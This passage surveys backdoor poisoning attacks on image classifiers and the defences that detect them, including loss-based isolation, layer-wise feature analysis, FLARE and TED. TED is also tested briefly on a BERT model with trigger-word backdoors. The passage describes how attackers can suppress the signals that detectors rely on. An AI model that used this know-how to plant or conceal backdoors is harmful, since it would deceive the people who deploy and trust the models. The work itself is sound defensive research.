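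Suppose a network has four layers and every gradient factor is 1. One pair of poisoned inputs has a score of 5 at every layer, so its sum is 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20. Another pair becomes similar only in the last layer, so its sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 8. The influence is two and a half times as strong in the first pair because early similarity raises more of the terms. Guan and colleagues argue that the first pair is typical, since similarity that begins in shallow layers tends to carry through to the deep ones, as it did with BadNets.

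The labels matter because they determine the signs of the error terms e(x) and e(x′). Suppose the output decides between two classes and the network gives each a probability of 0.5. The product of the errors is then 0.25 for two inputs with the same label and −0.25 for two inputs with opposite labels. When the product is negative, a step on one input harms the other, and harms it more if their activations are more similar. Similarity therefore speeds up learning only if the labels agree. This may partly explain why all-to-all and untargeted backdoors are slower to learn, since inputs with the same trigger have different labels in these attacks.

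The effect weakens as the errors shrink. Once the network assigns both poisoned inputs a probability of 0.95 for their shared label, the product of their errors is 0.0025, a hundredth of its earlier value. The two inputs then have little influence on each other, however similar they are, so the advantage of poisoned examples appears mainly at the start of training.

### Where the argument could fail

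The four-layer example assumes equal gradient factors, and the result can change if they differ:

| Gradient factors at the four layers | Sum for scores 5, 5, 5, 5 | Sum for scores 1, 1, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Similarity in the early layers hardly matters if the output is not very sensitive to those layers. It even slows learning if two inputs affect the output in opposite ways through them. Guan and colleagues do not report gradient factors for their trained networks, so we do not know which row is closest to a real backdoor.

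Guan and colleagues also ran their experiments on networks that differ from the kind they analysed. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in the image, so its gradient is a sum over positions. The inner product of two gradients therefore compares every position in one image with every position in the other. Two patches in different corners can reinforce each other even if the synchronization score, which compares matching positions, is low. A classifier with ten outputs also has ten errors per example instead of one. They leave the general case to future work and present the link between synchronization and loss reduction as a hypothesis.

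A different kind of experiment supports the idea that shallow computation plays a special role early in training. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer branch from the input directly to the classifier, alongside the usual 16-layer network, and averaged the two outputs. Early in training on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, the short branch had a higher attack success rate and the deep branch had higher clean accuracy. After one epoch with the BadNets attack, most poisoned images formed a tight cluster in the short branch but were scattered in the deep branch, often near their true classes.

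Zhu and colleagues also compared the sizes of the gradients at the outputs of the two branches. The ratio started near 1 for all examples and stayed there for clean ones, but it rose above 20 for examples poisoned with BadNets and above 1,000 for some clean-label attacks. The short branch in their defence contains an attention mechanism designed to pick out triggers, so the result does not isolate the effect of depth. The difference is also temporary, because the deep branch eventually learns the backdoor too unless the training prevents it.

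Their eight attacks included WaNet, and the short branch came to dominate there too. WaNet inputs stand out only in the deeper layers of an ordinary network, but a shallow network with its own path to the output can evidently learn to detect the warp. Therefore, when poisoned inputs become similar only in deep layers, this shows how that particular network processes the trigger, and does not prove that the trigger needs many layers.

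### Isolation precision

If the argument about depth is right, a filter based on early loss should catch BadNets inputs more often than WaNet inputs. To test this, Guan and colleagues selected the *n* examples with the lowest loss after each of the first five epochs, where *n* is the number of poisoned examples in the data. Isolation precision is the share of the selected examples that are poisoned, and Guan and colleagues reported the highest of the five values. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, selecting examples at random would give an expected precision of 10%.

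The table sets their results beside the earliest point at which Ahlers and colleagues could undo most of each attack by subtracting one average displacement:

| Attack | Isolation precision | One displacement works from |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91% | the first convolution |
| Blended overlay | 89% | the first convolution |
| WaNet | 72% | the second block |
| Input-aware | 90% | the fourth and last block |

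BadNets, the blended overlay and WaNet follow the predicted order. Input-aware triggers don't, because their displacements line up later in the network than those of any other trigger, yet the filter caught them about as often as BadNets. The two experiments used different networks and may have generated the input-aware triggers differently, so the comparison doesn't refute the prediction, but it suggests that depth alone doesn't determine how early a backdoor is learned. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, isolation precision was again about 90% for BadNets and input-aware triggers and 67% for WaNet. It was only 55% for SIG, which adds the same faint wave pattern to every poisoned image and should therefore make them similar from the input onwards. SIG is a clean-label attack, so its poisoned images also contain the ordinary features of the target class, which may matter more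 than the depth at which the pattern becomes visible.

The precision for BadNets is far above the 26% that Li and colleagues obtained from a plain ranking, probably in large part because they ranked the examples after epoch 20, when many clean examples also had a low loss. A defender would struggle to reproduce the higher figure exactly, since choosing the best of five epochs requires knowing which examples are poisoned, and isolating the right number of examples requires knowing the poisoning rate.

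For triggers intended to make poisoned inputs similar only in deep layers, isolation precision was far lower, at 25%.

### Self-influence as a reply

Guan and colleagues then proposed a detection score that does not depend on how quickly a network learns the backdoor. They compute the influence of an example on itself, which is

r(x; x) ≈ β‖∇ℓ(x)‖²,

using a separate model trained only on clean data. That model already classifies ordinary examples well, so their gradients are short. A poisoned plane with the label "bird" looks like a mistake to it, and the gradient is long. If the model gives the label "bird" a probability of 0.95 for a real bird and 0.01 for the plane, the errors at that output are 0.05 and 0.99, and their squares differ by a factor of almost 400.

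The researchers isolated the 10% of examples with the highest scores. For the triggers that had evaded the loss filter, precision averaged 90% over three runs, each with a different clean model.

Computing the score requires a clean model. A defender who has enough trustworthy data to train one may not need the suspect data, although a model trained on a smaller clean set might be good enough for screening. The score also relies on poisoned inputs having wrong labels, so ordinary labelling errors would score highly too, and clean-label attacks could escape detection because their labels are correct.

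### How training differs between attacks

Loss curves show how fast a network fits the poisoned examples but not what happens to their activations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, tracked the activations with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For an input X and its activation T in the last hidden layer,

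I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about which input the network received and H(X | T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known.

In an ordinary network, the mutual information I(X; T) is uninformative because nearly every image produces a slightly different activation, so T identifies X exactly and I(X; T) stays at its maximum. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the activations during training to blur small differences. A low I(X; T) for the poisoned inputs then means that their activations are almost indistinguishable, while a high value means that they still differ, for instance because they retain some of the original image.

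In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the attacks behaved differently:

- BadNets inputs formed a separate cluster early in training, which later split into smaller clusters. Their mutual information remained higher than that of clean classes, which Liu and colleagues explain by the network encoding both the patch and the original content.
- Inputs with a blended overlay also formed a separate cluster early, but a compact one, and their mutual information fell almost to zero.
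- WaNet inputs stayed mixed with clean ones at first and separated later into a looser cluster.
- In a clean-label attack that combines a patch with small adversarial changes to the image, the poisoned inputs started out scattered and gradually merged into the target class.

The timing fits the isolation results, since the loss filter caught the two attacks that clustered early more often than it caught WaNet. The final similarity fits less well, because isolation precision was about the same for BadNets and overlay inputs, even though BadNets inputs remain varied in the last hidden layer while overlay inputs collapse together. A shared component that appears early seems to be enough for fast learning, even if the rest of the activation continues to vary.

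An attack that the network learns quickly can still look normal by some measures. Liu and colleagues calculated how far the mutual information of the target class deviated from that of the other classes during training. At 10% poisoning, the average deviation was 0.28 for BadNets, 0.40 for WaNet and 0.44 for the blended overlay, so BadNets looked the most normal even though it was the easiest to isolate by its loss. At 1% poisoning, the I(X; T) of the target class as a whole ended up almost the same as that of clean classes for every attack they tested at that level, because the few poisoned inputs barely affected the class average.

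All of these measurements come from the last hidden layer, so they show when the poisoned inputs separate during training but not in which layer they first separate. The descriptions of the clusters are also based on t-SNE plots, which reduce the activations to two dimensions and can distort distances.

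## Finding the one layer where poisoned and clean inputs differ most

Most detectors look for poisoned inputs in the last hidden layer, but by then poisoned inputs may look like ordinary members of the target class. Jebreel and colleagues searched for a better layer by comparing poisoned inputs with the average clean input of the target class at every layer. They call the layer where the two differ most the critical layer. Finding it directly requires poisoned inputs, which a defender usually doesn't have, so their method, layer-wise feature analysis, estimates its position from clean inputs alone.

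The method is meant for a defender who has received a finished model that may contain a backdoor. The defender has a small set of clean, labelled images and wants to check each new input as it arrives.

### The procedure

The defender carries out the first four steps once for each class:

1. Run the clean images of the class through the network and average their activations at each layer from the middle of the network to the output.
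2. At each of these layers, take the cosine similarity between every clean image's activation and the class average. Then average these similarities.
3. Find the layer where this average similarity rises most compared with the previous layer. This is the layer of interest.
4. For each clean image, add up its similarities at the layer of interest and the two layers before it. Record the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these sums.
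5. For a new input, calculate the same sum using the averages of the class that the network predicts, and flag the input if the sum is too low.

If sₗ(x) is the cosine similarity at layer l and m is the layer of interest, the method flags x when

sₘ₋₂(x) + sₘ₋₁(x) + sₘ(x) < μ − 2.5σ.

The layer of interest is where the network moves clean images most strongly towards their own class, and it is not always the critical layer. Jebreel and colleagues plotted twelve combinations of attack and network. In eleven, the critical layer was the layer of interest or one of the two before it, which is why the sum covers three layers. The exception was WaNet on traffic signs, but one of the three layers still showed a visible gap.

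Their published algorithm has a small omission. If the layer of interest comes directly after the midpoint, the sum includes an earlier layer whose average the algorithm hasn't calculated. Starting one layer earlier fixes this.

### A ten-layer example

Suppose a network has ten layers and the similarities to the average of the predicted class are as follows:

| Layer | Clean images, average | Rise from previous layer | Suspicious input |
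|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | – | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

The largest rise for clean images is at layer 8, so the sum covers layers 6, 7 and 8. The clean average is 0.55 + 0.62 + 0.80 = 1.97. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is 1.97 − 0.25 = 1.72. The suspicious input sums to 0.46 + 0.41 + 0.48 = 1.35, so the method flags it. At layer 10 the same input is only 0.02 below the clean average, so a defender who looked only there would probably accept it.

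Cosine similarity worked better than Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two activations, when Jebreel and colleagues tested both on input-aware triggers with a threshold of two standard deviations. Cosine similarity detected 99.8% of poisoned inputs with 3.9% false alarms, while Euclidean distance detected 70.8% with 4.7%. They suggest that an activation's direction matters more for detection than its length.

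### Detection rates

Jebreel and colleagues tested the detector on ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and on MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, trained on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The six attacks were BadNets, a blended overlay, WaNet, ISSBA, input-aware triggers and the label-consistent attack. The last is a clean-label attack that slightly distorts images of the target class before adding a patch. The poisoning rate was 10% for WaNet and input-aware triggers and 5% for the others. The defender's clean set was a tenth of the clean test images.

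The table compares the share of poisoned inputs that their method detected with the share that activation clustering detected in the last hidden layer. All figures are percentages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, layer-wise analysis | CIFAR-10, activation clustering | GTSRB, layer-wise analysis | GTSRB, activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.4 | 99.5 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Blended overlay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
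| Label-consistent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4.8 |
| WaNet | 91.0 | 99.2 | 100 | 0.4 |
| ISSBA | 99.0 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.1 |
| Input-aware | 99.1 | 83.0 | 100 | 43.9 |
| **Average detection** | 98.1 | 96.9 | 100 | 24.7 |
| **Average false alarms** | 1.3 | 31.8 | 5.9 | 12.3 |

On CIFAR-10, activation clustering detected almost as many poisoned inputs as layer-wise analysis, but it also flagged nearly a third of the clean ones. On GTSRB, it missed almost all poisoned inputs except those made with ISSBA and some of those with input-aware triggers.

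The poisoning rate made little difference to layer-wise analysis. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, detection stayed above 99% at rates from 1% to 10%. This is unsurprising, because the method compares each input with clean images and doesn't depend on the poisoned inputs forming a group of a certain size.

Even a low false alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are poisoned. At its average rates on CIFAR-10, the method would flag 98 of these and about 1,340 clean inputs, so roughly 14 out of 15 alarms would be false.

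If the sums for clean images followed a normal distribution, only 0.6% would fall more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The observed rates of 1.3% and 5.9% are higher. This may be because the defender uses the same images to calculate the class average and to set the threshold. Each image contributed to the average, so it looks slightly more similar to that average than a new image would.

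This effect grows as the number of clean images per class falls. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a part shared by the class and an individual part of equal length, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. With 100 images in the class, new images score about 0.02 lower on the three-layer sum than the calibration images. With 29 images, they score about 0.07 lower, which is more than a quarter of the 0.25 margin in the ten-layer example. The clean sets contained about 100 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 29 on average for GTSRB, so the effect may explain part of the higher false alarm rate on GTSRB. Calibrating the threshold on separate images would avoid the effect.

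### Why the last hidden layer failed on traffic signs

The poor results of activation clustering on GTSRB could reflect a weak clustering method or an unsuitable layer. To find out, Jebreel and colleagues kept three detectors the same and changed only the features they received, using BadNets on GTSRB:

| Detector | Detection, last hidden layer | Detection, selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.3% | 96.3% |
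| SCAn, another statistical detector | 46.1% | 86.2% |
| Layer-wise analysis | 1.3% | 100% |

False alarms changed by less than two percentage points in each case. The choice of layer was therefore the problem, at least for this attack. In the last layer before the classifier, the activations of BadNets inputs had become so similar to those of clean inputs from the target class that neither clustering nor cosine similarity could separate them.

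It is less clear why the same layer was more useful on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB. The detection tests paired each dataset with a different network, so the traffic signs, MobileNetV2 or the combination could explain the difference. The attack also matters, since clustering detected 99.1% of ISSBA inputs on GTSRB.

Other research on CIFAR-10 also found that the last layers work for some attacks. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) plotted activations from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 and found that poisoned and clean inputs were clearly separated for attacks such as BadNets and the blended overlay. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, got more mixed results when they used activation clustering to screen inputs to a ResNet-18. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned input a higher suspicion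 score than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. The average over twelve attacks was 81.1%, with 100% for BadNets but only 54.1% for the blended overlay and 47.2% for WaNet.

Those two low scores may make the last hidden layer look worse than it is. Xie and colleagues calculated AUROC on images they had altered with noise and other changes. On ordinary test images, the same detector reduced WaNet's attack success rate from 93.7% to 23.8% without lowering clean accuracy, so it must have performed better than chance.

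Jebreel and colleagues also ran their detector on one layer at a time in ResNet-18. The table shows the detection rates for the later layers, where "combined" is the usual three-layer sum:

| Attack | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0% | 68.8% | 98.1% | 59.8% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Input-aware | 78.7% | 88.8% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 2.4% | 99.1% |

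Layer 8 was best for both attacks. It was also the layer of interest for input-aware triggers, but for WaNet the layer of interest was layer 9, where the detector caught only 59.8%. Including layers 7 and 8 raised this to 91.0%. The combined score is still seven points lower than with layer 8 alone, a loss that comes from not knowing in advance which of the three layers is best.

Layer 10, where the collapse occurs, is probably the network's output, with one score per class. Jebreel and colleagues count each block of convolutions as one layer, and a standard ResNet-18 has eight such blocks, plus an initial convolution and a final fully connected layer, which makes ten. Poisoned inputs that the network confidently assigns to the target class naturally resemble clean members of that class at the output. If layer 10 is the output, layer 9 is the last block before the classifier, and it still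 worked very well for input-aware triggers and moderately well for WaNet.

### Why the gap opens and closes

Jebreel and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in timing. In the second half of the network, clean images approach the average of their class because the network detects the features of that class. A poisoned image lacks the features of the target class, so it stays further from that class's average. Once the trigger takes effect, the poisoned image also moves towards the target class and the gap closes.

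Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, observed a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the patch-based Trojan attack. They plotted activations at four successive stages. The poisoned inputs started among the clean ones, began to drift away, moved mostly outside the clean region and finally rejoined the clean inputs. This supports the proposed sequence, but the plots are two-dimensional projections for a single attack and don't test the rule for choosing a layer.

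The method may detect a mismatch between an image's content and its predicted class, so the gap does not have to come from the trigger. A plane with a grey pixel is still a picture of a plane, so its activation in the middle of the network should differ from the average activation for birds with or without the pixel. This would explain why clean images are enough to choose the layer, because they show where the network starts to separate classes, which does not depend on the trigger. It would also explain why the method detects the label-consistent attack, since at test time the attacker puts the trigger on images from other classes.

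To see how much the trigger contributes, an analyst could measure how similar the same planes are to the average bird when the trigger is removed. If the curves for the poisoned and clean planes coincide up to the critical layer, the gap between poisoned planes and birds there comes from the ordinary content of the images. If the poisoned planes are further from the birds than the clean planes are, the trigger has increased the gap. Jebreel and colleagues compared poisoned inputs only with clean inputs that the network assigned to the target class, so we can't tell from their curves which explanation is correct.

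The layer-by-layer results suggest that the trigger does contribute in some attacks. At layer 5 of ResNet-18, the detector already caught 61.1% of input-aware triggers but almost none of the WaNet inputs. Input-aware triggers are visible patterns, which may move an activation away from that of any clean image, while WaNet's slight warp leaves most of the image intact. But the two attacks used different target classes, so the comparison is only rough.

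The method seems to flag few ordinary mistakes, such as a clean image of a plane that the network classifies as a bird, although a method that detects mismatches might be expected to flag them. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 8.5% of clean images, but the false alarm rate was only 1.4%. Presumably, most misclassified clean images already resemble the wrong class in the middle layers, whereas a poisoned image changes its apparent class in later layers.

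### Resembling each other and resembling the target class

A critical layer in the second half of the network is compatible with the finding that BadNets inputs resemble one another from an early layer onwards. That finding concerns the similarity between two poisoned inputs, whereas the critical layer is based on the similarity between a poisoned input and the average clean input of the target class.

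Suppose an activation has four coordinates, for plane features, frog features, bird features and the trigger. Birds are the target class, and the average clean bird is (0, 0, 1, 0). The attacker adds a trigger to a plane and a frog:

| Layer and trigger | Poisoned plane | Poisoned frog | Cosine with each other | Cosine with average bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow layer, patch | (1, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0.80 | 0 |
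| Shallow layer, warp | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Deep layer, either trigger | (1, 0, 4, 1) | (0, 1, 4, 1) | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In the shallow layer, the patch makes the plane and the frog similar to each other, but neither resembles a bird. The warp has not yet produced a common component, so the warped plane and frog resemble neither each other nor a bird. In the deep layer, the network has turned both triggers into bird features. For both triggers, similarity to the average bird is therefore low in the shallow layer and high in the deep layer, even though the network represents the patch much earlier than the warp.

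The critical layer is therefore a poor indicator of where the network first represents the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues found that the BadNets patch already had a consistent effect after the first convolution. Jebreel and colleagues describe the trigger as taking effect late, which is consistent with the network representing it early and converting it into features of the target class only in later layers.

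Poisoned inputs' similarity to the class average and their similarity to each other become linked near the output, where the shared label makes these inputs more alike. If two inputs each have a cosine similarity of c with the class average, and c is positive, their similarity to each other is at least 2c² − 1. With c = 0.8 this minimum is only 0.28, so both inputs can resemble the bird average and still differ considerably. With c = 0.95 it is about 0.81, so the two inputs must be similar.

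### Requirements and untested cases

The method needs clean examples of every class that an attacker might target. Jebreel and colleagues took theirs from the same test sets as the images they screened, which favours the method. If a defender's clean photographs come from a different camera or location, ordinary new inputs may be less similar to the class average and cause more false alarms.

Very small clean sets are also likely to be a problem, because a mean and standard deviation estimated from a few images are imprecise. Le and colleagues measured the effect of having fewer clean images on an earlier detector, which ranks an input's nearest clean neighbours at successive layers. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC fell from 87% with 20 clean images per class to 69% with two. Their own method, which also uses all layers, fell only from 99% to 95%. These results don't show how much the AUROC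 of layer-wise feature analysis would fall, but the difference between them suggests that a detector's design matters as well as the number of images.

An attacker who controls the training can also try to make poisoned inputs resemble the target class throughout the network. Jebreel and colleagues tested this with BadNets on CIFAR-10. Moderate pressure toward this resemblance lowered the detection rate only from 99.4% to 94.2%. Stronger pressure lowered it to 24% and then to zero, but clean accuracy also fell from about 91% to 80% or lower, so a user would probably reject the model. They tested only one way of adapting one attack, and others might preserve accuracy better.

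The detection results come from two small convolutional networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels. All the attacks used a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the defender could still compare each input with its predicted class, but Jebreel and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test transformers, where the choice of token could matter as much as the choice of layer.

Independent tests of layer-wise feature analysis are hard to find. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, a 2024 summary by Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, repeats the detection tables from 2023. Xie and colleagues compared their detector with ten other defences, and Le and colleagues compared theirs with four, but neither group included this method.

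## Following inputs through every layer instead of choosing one

Layer-wise feature analysis relies on three neighbouring layers, and Jebreel and colleagues tested it only on attacks with a single target class. With other labelling schemes, the best layer for detection can shift, and a detector that always uses the same layers can miss nearly every poisoned input. Some detectors therefore record activations throughout the network. FLARE, by Hou and colleagues, uses them to clean a training set, while Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) uses them to check individual inputs to a trained model.

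### The separating layer changes with the labels

Hou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two triggers, the BadNets patch and the WaNet warp. They tried each in all-to-one, all-to-all and untargeted attacks.

The labels changed how quickly the network learned the backdoor. During the first ten epochs, the attack success rate of both all-to-one backdoors rose rapidly towards 100%, while the rate for the all-to-all backdoors lagged behind clean accuracy and the rate for the untargeted ones stayed near zero. By the end of training the network had learned these too, and the BadNets patch succeeded on 83.4% of poisoned inputs in the all-to-all attack and 92.5% in the untargeted one. A filter that relies on an early drop in loss would have little signal to detect in the all-to-all and untargeted attacks.

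Hou and colleagues also mapped the image regions that most influenced each prediction, and these differed between attacks. In the all-to-one BadNets attack, the influential region was small and centred on the patch, but in the all-to-all and untargeted attacks it spread over the ordinary content of the image. In an all-to-all attack, the network needs that content to determine the label. In an untargeted attack, the training labels follow no rule, so the network presumably has to memorise individual poisoned images.

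Hou and colleagues plotted the activations of 2,000 training images at shallow, middle and deep layers to see where poisoned and clean inputs separate. With the BadNets patch, the all-to-all and untargeted attacks showed a clear separation in shallow and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10. In the all-to-all attack, the separation faded in deeper layers, where poisoned inputs have to join clean ones in several classes. When the all-to-all attack used a warp instead of the patch, they saw no clear separation in most layers.

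This is bad news for activation clustering, which uses only the last hidden layer. The table shows the percentage of poisoned training images that it found, next to the best result among all five existing defences that Hou and colleagues tested and the result for FLARE:

| Attack | Activation clustering | Best of five defences | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
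| BadNets, all-to-all | 0.0 | 20.4 | 100 |
| BadNets, untargeted | 0.7 | 9.4 | 100 |
| WaNet, all-to-one | 90.4 | 100 | 98.1 |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 0.0 | 13.1 | 95.8 |
| WaNet, untargeted | 0.3 | 8.8 | 80.5 |

The trigger is the same in the first three rows, and only the labels differ. A layer that works for one version of an attack can therefore fail for another that uses the same patch.

### How FLARE combines the layers

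FLARE needs the suspect training set but no clean images. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, backdoor included, and then follows these steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record the feature maps, the grids of numbers that the filters produce, at all hidden layers.
2. Put the feature maps on a common scale using batch normalisation, a standard component that stores the mean μ and variance σ² of each filter's output during training.
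3. Take the most unusual value from each feature map.
4. Join these values from all layers into one long vector per image.
5. Compress the vectors to a few dimensions and group them by density.
6. Drop the last layers one at a time until the clean images hold together as one group.
7. Split the images into two clusters and label the more stable one as poisoned.

The second step replaces each value a with the height of a bell curve at that point:

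p(a) = exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²).

The further a value is from the mean, the smaller its height. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, a value of 0 becomes 0.40, while 4 and −4 both become about 0.0001. The smallest height in a feature map therefore marks its most unusual value, whether very high or very low. Keeping only the smallest height discards its position, so a patch can produce the same signal anywhere in the image.

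The formula printed by Hou and colleagues lacks the square on a − μ. Without it, very high values would get small heights and very low values would get large ones, so the third step would miss the low values. The heights can also exceed 1, although the description assumes they lie between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.1, the peak is about 4. Anyone who reimplements the method can fix the range by leaving out the factor in front of the exponential.

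When Hou and colleagues kept one value per layer instead of one per filter, detection of sample-specific ISSBA triggers fell from 99.98% to 88.3%, and detection of the all-to-all BadNets patch fell from 100% to 89.6%. A standard ResNet-18 has 3,904 filters along its main path, so keeping one value per filter produces a long vector, which the fifth step compresses to make clustering manageable.

The sixth step is necessary because deep layers sort clean images by class. If FLARE kept these layers, planes, birds and frogs could each form a tight group, and the clustering might flag one of these groups as poisoned. In one test, the false alarm rate was 20.15% without this step and zero with it. FLARE therefore still has to choose the depth at which to stop, but it doesn't have to guess the single layer where the trigger stands out.

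FLARE measures a cluster's stability by raising the required density until the cluster breaks up:

stability = density at which the cluster splits − density at which it first appears.

For example, a poisoned cluster might appear at a density of 0.10 and split at 0.40, for a stability of 0.30, while a looser clean cluster might appear at 0.10 and split at 0.13, for a stability of 0.03. Poisoned images tend to be packed more tightly because they share trigger features. FLARE also uses stability to decide when it has dropped enough layers, which by default requires the larger cluster's stability to exceed 0.02.

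### Results on 22 attacks

The 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 were eight all-to-one, seven all-to-all and seven untargeted attacks, each at a poisoning rate of 10%. FLARE found more than 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of them and never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it found at least 93.7% of the poisoned images in each of ten attacks. At CIFAR-10 poisoning rates as low as 2%, it still found nearly all poisoned images in the five attacks that Hou and colleagues tested.

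FLARE did worst on the untargeted WaNet attack, where it missed about 970 of 5,000 poisoned images. After Hou and colleagues removed the images it found and trained a new network on the rest, the attack success rate was only 1.8%. A network trained on clean data scored 2.5% on the same test, so the missed images had not created a working backdoor.

That comparison with a clean network matters for untargeted attacks. After purification, the untargeted blended overlay still caused errors on 63.6% of test images. But it caused errors on 69.6% in a network trained without it, because the overlay itself makes images hard to recognise.

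FLARE is more sensitive to its settings than its main results suggest. When the stability threshold was raised from 0.02 to 0.04, FLARE wrongly flagged 33.9% of clean images in the label-consistent attack, and at 0.05 it flagged 40.7% in the all-to-all BadNets attack. On VGG-19, an older convolutional network, it flagged 9.9% of clean images in the untargeted BadNets attack even with the default settings. A defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned can't measure these rates to tune the threshold.

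As published, the procedure also labels one of the two clusters as poisoned even when the data are clean, though it flagged only 0.01% of a clean CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of a clean Tiny-ImageNet. The scaling step relies on batch normalisation. Most transformers use a different kind of normalisation that stores no average statistics, so they would need a substitute for this step.

### Ranking neighbours layer by layer

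FLARE needs many poisoned images at once. TED can test a single input, but needs clean images for comparison. Mo, Zhang and colleagues based TED, which they describe in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (2023), on the idea that a poisoned image of a plane that the network classifies as a bird has to move from being near planes to being near birds as it passes through the layers, whereas a clean image of a bird should stay near other birds.

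The defender takes the same number of clean reference images from each class. For a new input, TED notes the predicted class and sorts all the reference images by their distance from the input at one layer. The position of the first image from the predicted class is the input's rank at that layer. Suppose the network predicts "bird". The rank is 1 if the nearest reference image is a bird, and 12 if eleven images from other classes are closer than the nearest bird. Repeating this at every layer gives a sequence of ranks.

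Suppose a five-layer network has ten classes and the defender has 20 reference images of each. The network classifies two inputs as birds. The clean one has the ranks (12, 6, 3, 1, 1) and the poisoned one has (40, 55, 60, 48, 1). The table compares the ranks with invented averages and standard deviations for clean inputs:

| Layer | Average clean rank | Standard deviation | Clean input | Poisoned input | Poisoned input, standard deviations from average |
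|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 55 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 60 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 48 | 23 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |

The two inputs are identical by this measure at layer 5 but far apart at layer 4. Squaring the deviations and adding them over all layers gives 0.7 for the clean input and 793 for the poisoned one. This sum treats the layers as independent. TED instead uses principal component analysis to model how the ranks of clean inputs usually vary together, and flags sequences that don't fit.

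If the 200 reference images were in random order, the first bird would appear at about position 10 on average. The clean input's rank of 12 at the first layer is therefore close to chance, as expected from a layer that has barely begun to sort images by class. A rank of 60 is much higher than chance and means that the poisoned image still looks like something other than a bird, as poisoned inputs do at the critical layer.

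Ranks, unlike raw distances, can be compared across layers, because multiplying all distances at a layer by ten doesn't change the ranks. They also show roughly where the trigger turns into the wrong output. In the example, the poisoned input joins the birds between layers 4 and 5.

### Where TED works

Mo and colleagues designed a difficult test in which the backdoor works only on images from one class and the trigger differs from image to image. TED detected every poisoned input on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and falsely flagged about 5% of clean images. The closest competitor was Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between features in a late layer. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix detected 90% of poisoned inputs, but it also flagged 47% of the images that contained a trigger but came from a class on which the backdoor does not work. TED flagged 4% of those images.

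However, Beatrix detected 99.0% of poisoned inputs with ordinary input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10, while TED detected 91.6%. Following an input through every layer therefore does not guarantee better detection when a suitable single-layer test exists.

TED doesn't need every layer. When Mo and colleagues used a random quarter of the convolutional layers in an 18-layer network, accuracy mostly stayed above 90%. A small network has fewer layers to spare. In a four-layer network, the AUROC against a different attack was 74% with the convolutional layers alone and 98% when they added the outputs of the other layers.

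TED also works on text, but with more false alarms. Mo and colleagues tested it on BERT, a transformer language model, trained to recognise toxic tweets. They used two attacks that change only the stored vector of one trigger word. TED detected 92.1% of the poisoned inputs from one attack and 94.5% from the other, and flagged about one clean input in five. The detectors DAN, which uses the model's internal features, and STRIP, which perturbs the input, detected 93% to 95% of poisoned inputs and flagged 21% to 66% of clean ones.

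Some of TED's false alarms come from its threshold, which treats a fixed share of the clean reference images as outliers. TED would therefore flag about the same share of normal inputs on a clean model. An alternative rule flags only inputs more than four standard deviations from the mean. On CIFAR-10, this rule lowered the false alarm rate on a clean model to 0.7%, with a detection rate of 92.4% on a backdoored model.

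### Suppressed separability and TED's successors

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) showed that attackers can suppress the separation between poisoned and clean activations while keeping the backdoor effective. The paper examined the representation just before the final layer, leaving open whether the separation survives in other layers.

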